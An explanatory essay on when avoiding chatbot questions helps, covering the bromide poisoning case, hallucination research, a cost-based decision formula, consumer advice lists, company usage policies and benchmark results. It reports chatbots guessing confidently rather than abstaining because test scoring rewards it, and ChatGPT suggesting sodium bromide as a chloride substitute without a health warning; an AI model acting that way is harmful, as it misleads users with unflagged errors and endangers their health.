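# Avoiding questions that AI chatbots answer badly: the advice, the evidence and the costs

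## What is an avoidance rule, and when does following one help?

An AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Chatbots get some questions wrong, and both advice columns and the companies behind the chatbots tell people not to ask them certain questions. An avoidance rule is advice, or a habit, of the form "do not use a chatbot for questions of kind X". Someone who follows the rule does something else instead, such as seeing a professional, searching the web, guessing, or dropping the question. Whether the rule helps depends on this fallback as much as on the chatbot, but the advice often leaves it out.

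People cite one medical case in support of such rules. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT, spent three months using sodium bromide he had bought online in place of table salt. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and noticed that the literature dealt only with cutting down on sodium, so he experimented on himself by cutting out chloride. He later came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, but within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. He had bromism, a poisoning by bromide salts that was common in the early twentieth century and is now rare. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3.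 He stayed in hospital for three weeks and explained the experiment as his condition improved.

The man said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors think the reply probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. They never saw the conversation, and nobody can say how he worded his question, whether he mentioned food, or whether the answer carried a warning. The doctors inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

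Reporters at 404 Media also got sodium bromide as a suggestion, with a request for more context but no warning, according to Futurism's *Bro Moment*. In *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* (2025), Nate Anderson of Ars Technica describes asking the then-current free version of ChatGPT how to replace chloride in a diet. The answer began with a question about the goal and listed three possibilities, including cutting down on salt, but it still mentioned bromide.

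OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which say the service is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Komando (2026), a technology columnist, has since turned the case into a rule for the public. *10 questions you should never ask your AI chatbot* includes "What can I swap for this?" and tells readers to ask a doctor or pharmacist about anything they eat, drink or take. The column states as fact that the man asked what he could use instead of table salt, though his doctors did not know whether he had. The rule is also very broad, and read literally it covers a cook who needs a substitute for buttermilk.

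### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a statistical model trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. A second stage of training, often using human ratings, steers it towards helpful replies but also makes it tend to agree with the user. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (2026) explains that the resulting system produces plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. Many chatbots can now search the web, which reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

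A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented source. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates. The same models almost never misspell a word, because spelling follows patterns they can learn from enough text, but they can't work out a person's birthday from other facts. OpenAI compares this to software that can learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs, but that no amount of training will enable to tell a pet's date of birth from a picture.

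*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this. In a simplified setting, a model that has completed only the first stage of training hallucinates at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals avoid this problem because they appear many times. The minimum error rate holds even if the training text contains no errors.

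Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring works against it. Most tests of AI models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that always guesses comes out ahead. OpenAI's own figures for two of its 2025 models, on a test of short factual questions, show how far this can go:

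| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, the model with nearly three times as many errors wins.

The wording of an answer is also a weak guide to whether it is right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), so a hedge is some sign of error. But wording scored only 0.56 for separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The team tested no proprietary models and ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort, and some of the questions came from a set designed to trip models up. The error rates are therefore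 a poor guide to what a user of a leading chatbot will meet, and the weak link between wording and accuracy is the more useful finding here.

Models also fail where people don't expect them to. People see a chatbot write a poem or answer an intricate question and conclude that it can surely do simple arithmetic. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) calls this inference understandable but incorrect. Models have uneven capability, or a "jagged frontier", meaning that they fail at some things people find easy while succeeding at things people find hard. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested this with 17 kinds of visual puzzle, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, a strong performer in reasoning and coding, scored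 3.5%. Newer models have come out since the test appeared in July 2026, so these scores will have dated more than the general finding.

Because a chatbot's capability is uneven, its average accuracy is a bad basis for deciding whether to use it. The economist Joshua Gans explains why in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), using the analogy of a bridge. The pylons are facts the model has learned, and the planks between them are its guesses, which sag more on longer spans. Suppose spans of two metres and eight metres alternate. The average span is five metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average that the walker experiences is 6.8 metres. A walker who tolerates spans of up to six metres should refuse the bridge, even though the five-metre average makes it look safe. A walker who could see the pylons would use the short spans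 and avoid the long ones.

An avoidance rule tells people roughly which questions a chatbot is likely to answer badly. An accurate rule lets people use a chatbot that they would otherwise do better not to use at all. If the rule covers too many questions, people miss out on answers that would have been reliable.

### Relying too much, relying too little

Researchers call the two mistakes overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting, or never asking for, an AI answer that would have been right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the pair to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 about the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Recent work such as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines underreliance more narrowly, as rejecting correct advice, which presupposes that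 the person has seen the advice. Underreliance that results from avoiding a question is much harder to count, because nobody finds out what the chatbot would have answered.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of a chatbot for community health workers in India, firmly treats acting on a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a correct one. A health worker who rejects a correct answer can fall back on training, supervisors and peers, so the chatbot has at worst added nothing. One who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) holds that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance and has had too little study. The two positions are compatible because the harm of rejecting a correct answer depends on what other help is available. For a person with no training and no supervisor, missing a correct answer may be a serious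 loss.

People can also guard against overreliance by asking and then checking the answer. Komando's own list sometimes recommends this. For rewiring an outlet, it suggests having the AI explain the job and then hiring a licensed electrician. If the man with the sodium bromide had shown ChatGPT's reply to a pharmacist, he would very probably have gone back to table salt. The weakness is that people skip the check. *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment in which people answering medical questions with access to an AI checked facts significantly less and did worse.

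People can also include more information in their questions. Sadi and colleagues gave their models each question twice, once in full and once without its subject, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on about a third of the stripped questions. Among the answers they gave, the error rate rose from 39.1% for full questions to 52.0% for stripped ones. Counting every prompt, including those where the models asked for clarification, they answered 59.9% of the full questions correctly and 38.5% wrongly, compared with 31.8% and 34.5% of the stripped ones. In this experiment, the main gain from a complete question was more right answers. Few people would leave out this much, but "what can replace chloride?" and "what can I safely eat instead of table salt?" differ in a similar way, because only the second makes clear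 that someone will eat the substitute.

### A rule for deciding

Take a single question. Let e_A be the chance that the chatbot's answer is wrong and e_F the chance that the fallback's answer is wrong. Let L be the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and let c_A and c_F be what the chatbot and the fallback cost in time and money. Avoiding the chatbot makes sense when

e_A × L + c_A > e_F × L + c_F

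The left side is the expected loss from asking the chatbot, and the right side is the expected loss from using the fallback. Gans's model is based on a similar comparison between the AI and an outside option, given the stakes.

Suppose a chatbot gets 6% of questions about mixing medicines wrong, a pharmacist gets 1% wrong, and phoning the pharmacist costs $10 more in time than typing the question. Phoning reduces the chance of error by five percentage points, so avoiding the chatbot is worthwhile when an error would cost more than $10 ÷ 0.05, or $200. A dangerous interaction would easily cost more than that, but a mildly upset stomach might not.

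Under the formula, high stakes favour avoidance only when the chatbot is more likely to be wrong than the fallback. If the fallback is less reliable, raising L strengthens the case for asking the chatbot. The argument "This is too important to ask an AI" is therefore incomplete without an account of what the person will do instead.

In the bromide case, the formula gives a clear case for asking a pharmacist instead of ChatGPT, but a less clear one for the man reading on his own. The potential loss was enormous, a pharmacist was easy to consult, and a pharmacist was very unlikely to suggest sodium bromide. His own reading might have led him to it. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, recommends the compound for epilepsy and says that it tastes very like common salt and may replace it in food. There is no evidence that this note shaped ChatGPT's answer, but it shows that a determined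 reader with a search engine could have reached the same bad idea without AI.

The formula simplifies by using one L for both sources, although their mistakes may differ in severity. Kalai and colleagues point out that overstating a lift's capacity is worse than making a small slip when helping a student revise. If the fallback is to do nothing, the right side has to include the loss from having no answer. If the user asks and then checks the answer, e_A becomes the chance that an error gets past the check, and c_A increases to include the effort of checking.

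The same reasoning can apply to a model's decision whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues show that if a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses three, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a model did this well, its users would have less need for avoidance rules.

### From one question to a whole kind

The formula is hard to apply because a user rarely knows e_A, the chance that the chatbot will get a particular question wrong. An avoidance rule instead gives the same advice for a whole kind of question, so its reliability depends on how well the questions are grouped.

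Stringham and colleagues, who also tested whether teaching people such groupings helps, offer a way to measure this. They start from a failure pattern, a description of a group of questions on which a given model often errs. "Linear equations in one variable" might be one, and the matching avoidance rule is "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable" (LLM being short for large language model). Two numbers then describe the pattern:

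- Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall under the pattern.
- The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right answers within the pattern.

A rule with low coverage misses most errors. A rule can easily get high coverage by being too broad, as "complex problem solving" would cover many errors but also many correct answers, which lower the error ratio. A ratio of 0.33 means that one answer in four is wrong. Stringham and colleagues note that this might seem too low to be worth a warning, yet could deserve one in medical diagnosis, so they let the threshold depend on the setting. Dividing the error ratio by one plus itself also gives the average e_A for questions of that kind, which is the missing term in the formula.

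Suppose people have 1,000 questions for a chatbot, which would answer 50 of them wrongly. An avoidance rule covers 100 of the questions, of which the chatbot would get 10 wrong and 90 right. The rule therefore has a coverage of 20% (10 of the 50 errors) and an error ratio of 0.11 (10 divided by 90). People follow the rule half the time, and are no more likely to follow it when the chatbot would be wrong than when it would be right. Fifty questions therefore go to the fallback, which prevents 5 of the chatbot's errors and gives up 45 of its right answers.

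Whether this is a good trade depends on what the fallback does with those 50 questions.

| Fallback's error rate | Chatbot errors prevented | Errors the fallback adds | Total errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule in force | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 55 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 2% | 5 | 1 | 46 |

The rule helps only if the fallback is wrong less than 10% of the time, which is the chatbot's own error rate on questions of this kind. It therefore helps with a fallback that is wrong 2% of the time and does harm with one that is wrong 20% of the time. Anyone who instead used the chatbot's 5% error rate across all 1,000 questions would wrongly reject a fallback that errs 7% of the time.

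Even in the good case, the gain is modest. If everybody followed the rule and the fallback were wrong only 2% of the time, there would still be 42 errors, because 40 of the original 50 were on questions the rule doesn't cover. If using the fallback costs $10 more than asking the chatbot, people who follow the rule half the time spend $500 to avoid four errors, or $125 per error. That is worth paying for questions about drug interactions but not for pub-quiz questions.

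The figures in the table also depend on the person having a reasonably good fallback, which not everyone has. Some people recognise that they should not use a language model for a task but cannot do the task themselves, which Stringham and colleagues list as an open problem. If such a person can only guess and is wrong half the time, following the rule on those 50 questions prevents 5 chatbot errors but adds 25 wrong guesses.

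## What are users told not to ask, and who tells them?

Journalists write the most familiar rules about what not to ask a chatbot, in numbered lists for general readers. AI companies put others in their help pages and terms of use, public-interest groups publish guides, and many users set their own limits. To judge a rule, a person needs to know how often the chatbot errs on the questions the rule covers, and how often whatever the person would use instead errs on them. Published advice seldom gives either figure.

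### Consumer lists

Komando's column of 6 December 2026 gives a reason for each of its ten questions, so they are easy to sort.

| What not to ask for | Main reason | Support in the column |
|---|---|---|
| Whether something is legal and you'll get caught | Privacy | A statement by OpenAI's chief executive |
| A check of your tax return | Privacy | Google's rules on keeping chats |
| A strong password | Likely error | A test of 50 passwords |
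| Fake five-star reviews | Illegality | The size of the fine |
| Whether breaking news is true | Likely error | None |
| A substitute for something | High stakes | The bromide case |
| Whether you are having a heart attack | Urgency | None |
| Whether to leave your spouse | Flattery | None |
| Which stock will double | Likely error | None |
| How to rewire an outlet | High stakes | None |

Three of the ten items are listed because chatbots are likely to get them wrong, and only the one about passwords cites a test of chatbot output. Irregular, a security firm, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for 50 passwords and got the same one 18 times. If those 18 count as failures and the other 32 as successes, the error ratio is 18/32, or 0.56. It is higher if any of the 32 followed a pattern that hackers could learn.

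The formula for deciding when to avoid a chatbot also supports the password item most strongly. A single password from a chatbot looks random, so a user can't tell by inspecting it that anything is wrong. Komando recommends using a password manager's generator instead, which costs almost nothing and is far less likely to produce a guessable password.

Four of the other items would still apply even if chatbots never made a mistake. In a lawsuit, OpenAI might have to hand over a chat about a crime. Google keeps Gemini chats for up to three years if it picks them for human review. The US Federal Trade Commission can fine a business up to $53,088 per violation for fake reviews. Someone with chest pain who stops to type a question loses minutes before calling an ambulance, however good the answer. A human adviser can't answer the stock question either, because nobody knows which share will double.

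Komando's headline includes the word "never", but the text is less strict. Readers may have a chatbot check a tax return once they have blacked out their Social Security number. Seven of the ten items also name a fallback, such as two news outlets or a friend who will tell the truth, but the fallback may not be available. For anything a reader eats, drinks or takes, the advice is to ask a doctor or pharmacist. Yet Komando opens with OpenAI's figures that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT a health question every day, and that seven in ten of those chats take place while the doctor's office is closed.

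Engadget, a technology news site, had published similar advice by late November. InternetUA's *9 запитань, які не варто ставити ChatGPT* (2026) summarises Engadget's nine questions in Ukrainian. Their topics include private data, legal loopholes, divorce, building work, tax returns, sports bets and looking for signs that ChatGPT is self-aware. The summary contains no error rates. The concern about tax is that ChatGPT may apply outdated law or make arithmetic errors, whereas Komando's concern is privacy. These problems need different precautions, since blacking out a Social Security number does not prevent a wrongly claimed deduction.

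An earlier Engadget list, *Never Use ChatGPT For These Five Tasks* (James, 2026), warned readers in September against trusting ChatGPT with sensitive information. The page's publishing data give "PAA Tools" as the source of the idea and "Evergreen" as the intent. PAA probably stands for "People Also Ask", Google's panel of related searches, and an evergreen article is one that editors expect to stay useful for a long time. If that reading is right, the list began with what people search for and not with a test of ChatGPT. Engadget also expected it to outlast the version of ChatGPT that readers had at the time.

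Older advice looks much the same. BGR's *5 Things You Should Never Ask ChatGPT To Do* (2025) warns against using ChatGPT for medical advice, mental health support, deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), hateful content and processing personal data. Only the first two concern the quality of answers. BGR calls medical use "a very bad idea" because ChatGPT can hallucinate a diagnosis, but it doesn't say how often this happens, and it accepts medical use if readers check the answer against an authoritative source. On mental health, it cites the suicide of a 14-year-old who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot, which BGR acknowledges is a different company's product.

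Testing seems to produce a shorter list. SlashGear's *4 Tasks ChatGPT Is Terrible At* describes hours spent trying functions that users had complained about, and reports that it was "surprisingly difficult" to find tasks that ChatGPT did terribly. ChatGPT could change its conversational style, transcribe text from images and set regular reminders. On health, the article argues that mistakes aren't common, but that one about hospital test results could be deadly serious. This claim is more careful than BGR's, and it lets a reader decide that a result is minor enough to ask about.

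### What the companies tell their users

OpenAI's own advice is milder than the lists. *Responsible use of ChatGPT at work* (2025), a page for new business customers revised in May 2026, asks people to double-check critical facts against trusted sources. It also advises them to consult a qualified expert, or follow their employer's policy, before acting on important health, legal or financial decisions, which leaves them free to ask ChatGPT first. Komando tells people not to ask the chatbot about recent events, whereas OpenAI recommends turning on web search and opening the links that ChatGPT cites.

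A usage policy sets the conditions on which a company supplies its service, and a customer who breaks them can lose access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, prohibited uses such as threats and weapons development. It also prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a suitably qualified professional took part.

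Within days, people were posting that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical or legal questions. According to the technology site KnowTechie, the betting platform Kalshi posted a "JUST IN" alert saying so and later deleted it. Fact Crescendo's *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice* (2025) describes posts that included screenshots of supposedly blocked questions. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied on 3 November that the claim was "not true". Singhal wrote that the terms had not recently changed on this point, that the model behaved as before, and that ChatGPT would remain "a great resource to help people understand legal and health information".

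The clause was easy to misread because it doesn't specify whose "provision" of advice it covers. The provider could be a user who passes ChatGPT's answers on to a client, or it could be ChatGPT, answering the user. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* favours the first reading, that people shouldn't apply ChatGPT's advice to someone else without consulting a professional. CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, took the second reading in *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing*, where it wrote that diagnosing a condition or drafting legal documents "remains outside the system's permitted scope". CLEAR was right that the policy restated existing limits, but it mistook a rule about what customers may do for a rule about what ChatGPT may do. Anyone who believed CLEAR's reading had a reason to stop asking ChatGPT such questions,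 although OpenAI had never told them to.

OpenAI has since rewritten the clause. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a licensed professional's involvement. It also forbids suggesting that the AI holds professional credentials. The new wording removes most of the ambiguity, because someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash is not building a tool for others. OpenAI's short summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), mentions clearer "requirements for high-stakes uses" but not this clause.

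Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, draws a similar line in more detail. It requires a qualified person to review certain AI recommendations before anyone receives them as advice, and the recipient must be told that AI played a part. In medicine, this applies to diagnoses, medication changes and interpretations of an individual's symptoms or test results. General information, such as how a treatment works or what a law says, is exempt, and so is help understanding a doctor's diagnosis.

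Anthropic's policy does not make clear whether its review requirement covers people who ask Claude about their own symptoms. The policy applies to individuals who use Claude's apps, and its list includes interpreting symptoms. But the review has to happen before advice reaches "an individual who might rely on it", which suggests a business or professional serving someone else.

Both companies say that general information is fine but that advice tailored to one person needs a professional. That rule is sensible for a firm that sells advice, but it could backfire as a habit for people typing questions. For example, asking what is safe to eat instead of table salt is a request for tailored advice, but it is also the safer way to ask.

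In terms of use that took effect in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) said its chatbot, Copilot, was "for entertainment purposes only" and told people not to rely on it for important advice. In the same terms, Microsoft asked users to check Copilot's information before making decisions, which suggests it expected them to use the chatbot for more than entertainment. Microsoft has since confirmed that the entertainment wording needs to change, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*.

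Microsoft (2026) presents Copilot as a way to get from an idea to finished work in an August 2026 guide to how it works and its limits. Microsoft tells users to review all content before acting on it, and advises those with depression or thoughts of suicide to seek professional help. Two other points in the guide bear on the consumer lists. Microsoft says Copilot can run code to complete complex calculations, so a general warning about chatbots' arithmetic may be out of date for some products. It also says Copilot performs best in English, so the error rate depends on a question's language as well as its topic. That could matter to InternetUA's Ukrainian readers, whose list sorts questions only by topic.

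None of these documents was written mainly to help users choose between a chatbot and something else. Usage policies and terms also allocate blame, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the disclaimers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a way to shift liability. Companies therefore have a reason to word their warnings broadly, whatever their models' error rates.

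### A public-interest guide

Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation that sells no chatbot, published *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* in 2026. The guide recommends AI for brainstorming, drafting and low-stakes tasks. It advises caution with facts and sources, emotional support, the fair portrayal of social groups, and medical, legal, financial and safety advice. Unlike the consumer lists, it also tells readers not to reject AI without exploring how to use it. It adds that a tool that does something badly now may do it well later, and that another product may already do it better.

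Gradient Institute offers a two-part test instead of a long list of forbidden questions. Users ask whether accuracy matters and whether they can easily check the output. If both answers are yes, AI is probably fine, and if not, they should be cautious. Taken literally, the test fails when accuracy doesn't matter. Someone who wants a silly name for a boat would answer no to the first part and so be told to be cautious, although the guide recommends AI for exactly that kind of task. A few lines later, the guide gives a better version, warning against relying solely on AI when errors are hard to detect and have serious consequences. This covers two terms of the formula, the chance that an error gets past the check and the loss if it does, but leaves out the fallback's error rate.

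Gradient Institute also shows how hard it is to sort questions by topic. It gives meal planning as an example of a low-stakes task, then cites the bromide case to warn that "even AI meal-planning can be dangerous". Both statements are reasonable, because a request for five dinners under 30 minutes and a request for a chemical to replace salt could both pass as meal planning. A reader can't tell from the topic's name which one is risky. Finding out how far such topics match chatbots' real errors requires separate evidence.

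The guide gives better evidence than the other sources of advice. It links to a study of chatbots including Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI in which, according to the guide, half of the answers to medical questions were inaccurate and incomplete. It also links to work on AI tools for legal research. Komando and BGR give readers no sources to follow up on either subject. But an error rate for medical questions in general doesn't show whether a chatbot is likely to be wrong about a particular reader's question, and the guide gives no matching figure for what people would find without AI.

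Gradient Institute tells readers not to share personal medical or financial information unless they understand and accept the provider's rights over it. Following this privacy advice can make answers less accurate. Users can usually leave out a name or Social Security number without affecting accuracy, but whether a new medicine is safe for someone depends on the other medicines they take.

### The rules people make for themselves

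Users also set their own limits on what they ask, and these often have little to do with the published lists. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who had used a language model, 68% said they had come across a hallucination. About half of these users said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a significant one.

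Few responded by giving up on chatbots. One participant went back to ordinary web searches, and two used ChatGPT only in a supporting role. Another avoided it for university work because they wanted to do the work unaided, a reason unrelated to accuracy. More often, people kept asking questions but varied how much they trusted the answers. "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", one wrote, but their trust fell to 70–80% when the information had to be correct.

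The most developed rule in the survey came from a participant who relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important, complex questions in unfamiliar fields. This person was more likely to check an answer when a mistake would do more harm, when they knew too little to judge it, and when it seemed illogical. The rule is closer to the formula than anything in the consumer lists because it accounts for both the loss from an error and the chance of missing one. However, it is a rule for checking answers, and the last condition applies only once the user has seen the answer.

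The rule also depends on errors being visible. Among participants who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said that poor content was the main sign. They would have missed a fluent, plausible invention, so they wouldn't have known to report it. Fourteen percent of users weren't sure whether they had ever seen a hallucination.

It is uncertain how much people check what chatbots tell them. In the survey, 38% said they always verify it, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said never. Ryser and colleagues also cite lower figures, including a survey by the accounting firm EY in which only 27% of users in Germany regularly verified AI content. Some of their own participants claimed to check everything but also admitted accepting AI summaries uncritically. The team recruited through its university, LinkedIn and email, which probably brought in people more careful than average. Because participants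 were describing their own behaviour, the survey is better evidence of the rules people believe they follow than of what they do.

The study also predates most of the published advice, and its participants were describing the ChatGPT of two years ago. Someone who decided then that it couldn't be trusted with a subject may well still avoid asking it about that subject, without having tried again.

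### Never ask, or ask and then check?

Nearly all of this advice covers health, law and money, and most of it recommends consulting a professional for important decisions. Advisers disagree about whether people may ask the chatbot first.

| Source | Date | Instruction on high-stakes questions | Evidence of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komando | December 2026 | Don't ask, with exceptions | One test, of passwords |
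| InternetUA, on Engadget's list | November 2026 | Don't ask; consult a person | None |
| BGR | 2025 | Don't ask, or else check the answer | None |
| OpenAI, workplace page | Revised May 2026 | Ask, then consult an expert before acting | None |
| Microsoft, guide to Copilot | August 2026 | Ask, then review before acting | Weak points listed, without rates |
| Gradient Institute | July 2026 | Be cautious and involve an expert | Links to studies of medical and legal answers |

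The companies are best placed to fill the last column. OpenAI has published error rates for its models in its research on hallucination, but its workplace page only warns that ChatGPT "can be inaccurate". A business customer who reads that page cannot tell whether to expect one in three answers to be wrong or one in three hundred.

Most of the advice also names a product without saying which version. Gradient Institute is a partial exception, since it gives GPT-4o as an example of flattery and notes that the problem is generally subtler in current models. The omission matters because versions can differ greatly. OpenAI's o4-mini made nearly three times as many errors as gpt-5-thinking-mini, a model from the same year. A rule about "ChatGPT" would apply equally to both, and to whatever model OpenAI next releases under that name.

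Suppose someone's blood test comes back with one figure marked as high. The instructions differ on what they should do. BGR would send them to a doctor or a website such as WebMD, and would accept a chatbot only if they checked its answer. Komando's general rule allows them to use AI to understand the result if a human makes the final decision. OpenAI would let them ask about their own figure but tell them to see a doctor before changing any medication. Under Anthropic's policy, explaining what the test measures is general information, but interpreting this person's figure is among the uses that can require a qualified reviewer. Under Gradient Institute's test, they should be cautious, because accuracy matters and a layperson can't easily check the answer.

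These differences matter mostly over the weekend, before the doctor's office opens on Monday. They determine whether the person reads a general web page about the test, gets an explanation of their own result that may contain a mistake, or waits without knowing whether the figure is urgent.

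## Do AI errors fall into kinds of question that users can recognise?

An avoidance rule works only if the model's errors cluster in certain kinds of question and people can recognise those kinds before they ask. The second condition can fail, as it did with sodium bromide, because a question about replacing chloride doesn't look medical. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that errors do cluster, but the clusters depend less on the topics on consumer lists than on whether a question includes a picture, how long the task is and whether the facts are still changing. The clusters also differ between models and can shrink a great deal within months.

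### Easy questions that models still get wrong

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Others involve sorting a list, obeying a formatting instruction or keeping track of an object as it moves. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, wording or layout but need the same skill. The team kept an original only if at least three of four people answered it correctly with just pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, which typically took about a minute.

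A model can answer the same question differently from one try to the next, so the team ran every prompt six times on every model. Three of the resulting scores matter here:

- Single-try accuracy is the share of all answers that are right.
- The ceiling is the chance that at least one of 16 answers in a family (four to each prompt) is right.
- The floor is the chance that all 16 are right.

If a model answers a prompt correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those six answers, drawn at random, are all correct is C(c,4) ÷ C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. The floor for the family is the product of these chances for its four prompts.

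If a model answers three prompts in a family correctly all six times and the fourth correctly five times, its single-try accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth prompt, and only five leave out the wrong answer, so that prompt scores 5/15. The floor for the family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33, or 33%, whereas it would have been 100% without the one wrong answer.

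| Model | Single-try accuracy | Ceiling: at least one of 16 right | Floor: all 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

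The top five models score between 96% and 98% on a single try but average 85.8% when every answer has to be right. The single-try score is the relevant one for somebody with one question, while the lower score is closer to the experience of somebody who has a chatbot read a box of receipts and needs every total to be correct.

The same figures suggest how errors cluster. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must cluster. But they cluster on particular prompts much more than on kinds of prompt. Gemini 4 Carbon's floor was 80.5%, only slightly above the 77.4% expected if failing one prompt had no bearing on failing the other three in the family. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model had trouble with exactly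 one prompt and answered the other three correctly every time.

Different models often fail on the same prompt. In one family of four variants of a spatial reasoning prompt, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants produced 11 wrong answers in total. A user who had seen a model answer those three correctly would have had no reason to avoid the fourth. After seeing it fail the fourth, the user would have gained little by avoiding the other three.

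These error rates do not carry over to everyday use, because the team looked for prompts that cause embarrassing failures. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd in such a capable system. They chose the variants in a similar way. However, 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the test is not simply a list of those models' own mistakes. Everyday use also differs because many chatbots now have search or code tools, which the tested models lacked.

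People working alone got 90.8% of the surviving original questions right, which is lower than the single-try accuracy of each of the top five models, even though the questions were chosen to make models fail. The comparison is rough because people did not see the variants of these questions, but the models were about as accurate on the variants as on the originals.

### Questions with pictures

The clearest cluster in Kelly and colleagues' results involves pictures. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second judge from a different company attributed 72%. The two most common faults were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Many of the answers were off by only one.

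This cluster easily meets the second condition, because users can see whether a question comes with a picture. The errors are concentrated there partly because the team built the test with pictures in 58% of the prompts. Kelly and colleagues' counts imply that the 18 models together got at least 12% of the picture prompts wrong and at most 6% of the text prompts. "Questions with a picture" has a coverage of at least 73% and an error ratio of at least 0.13. Someone who never asked questions with pictures would avoid most of the errors but would give up as many as seven right answers for each wrong one avoided.

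Medical examinations show a similar cluster with questions that nobody chose for their power to trip up a model. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, used 7,485 questions from 2019 to 2024, with results from almost 120,000 student sittings. The examination board restricts access to the questions, so models are less likely to have met them in training. On the first of the two examinations, which students take after their second year, the published percentages convert into these counts:

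| Model | Errors on 3,227 text questions | Errors on 520 picture questions | Coverage of "has a picture" | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 14 | 54% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 41 | 72% | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 91 | 79% | 0.21 |

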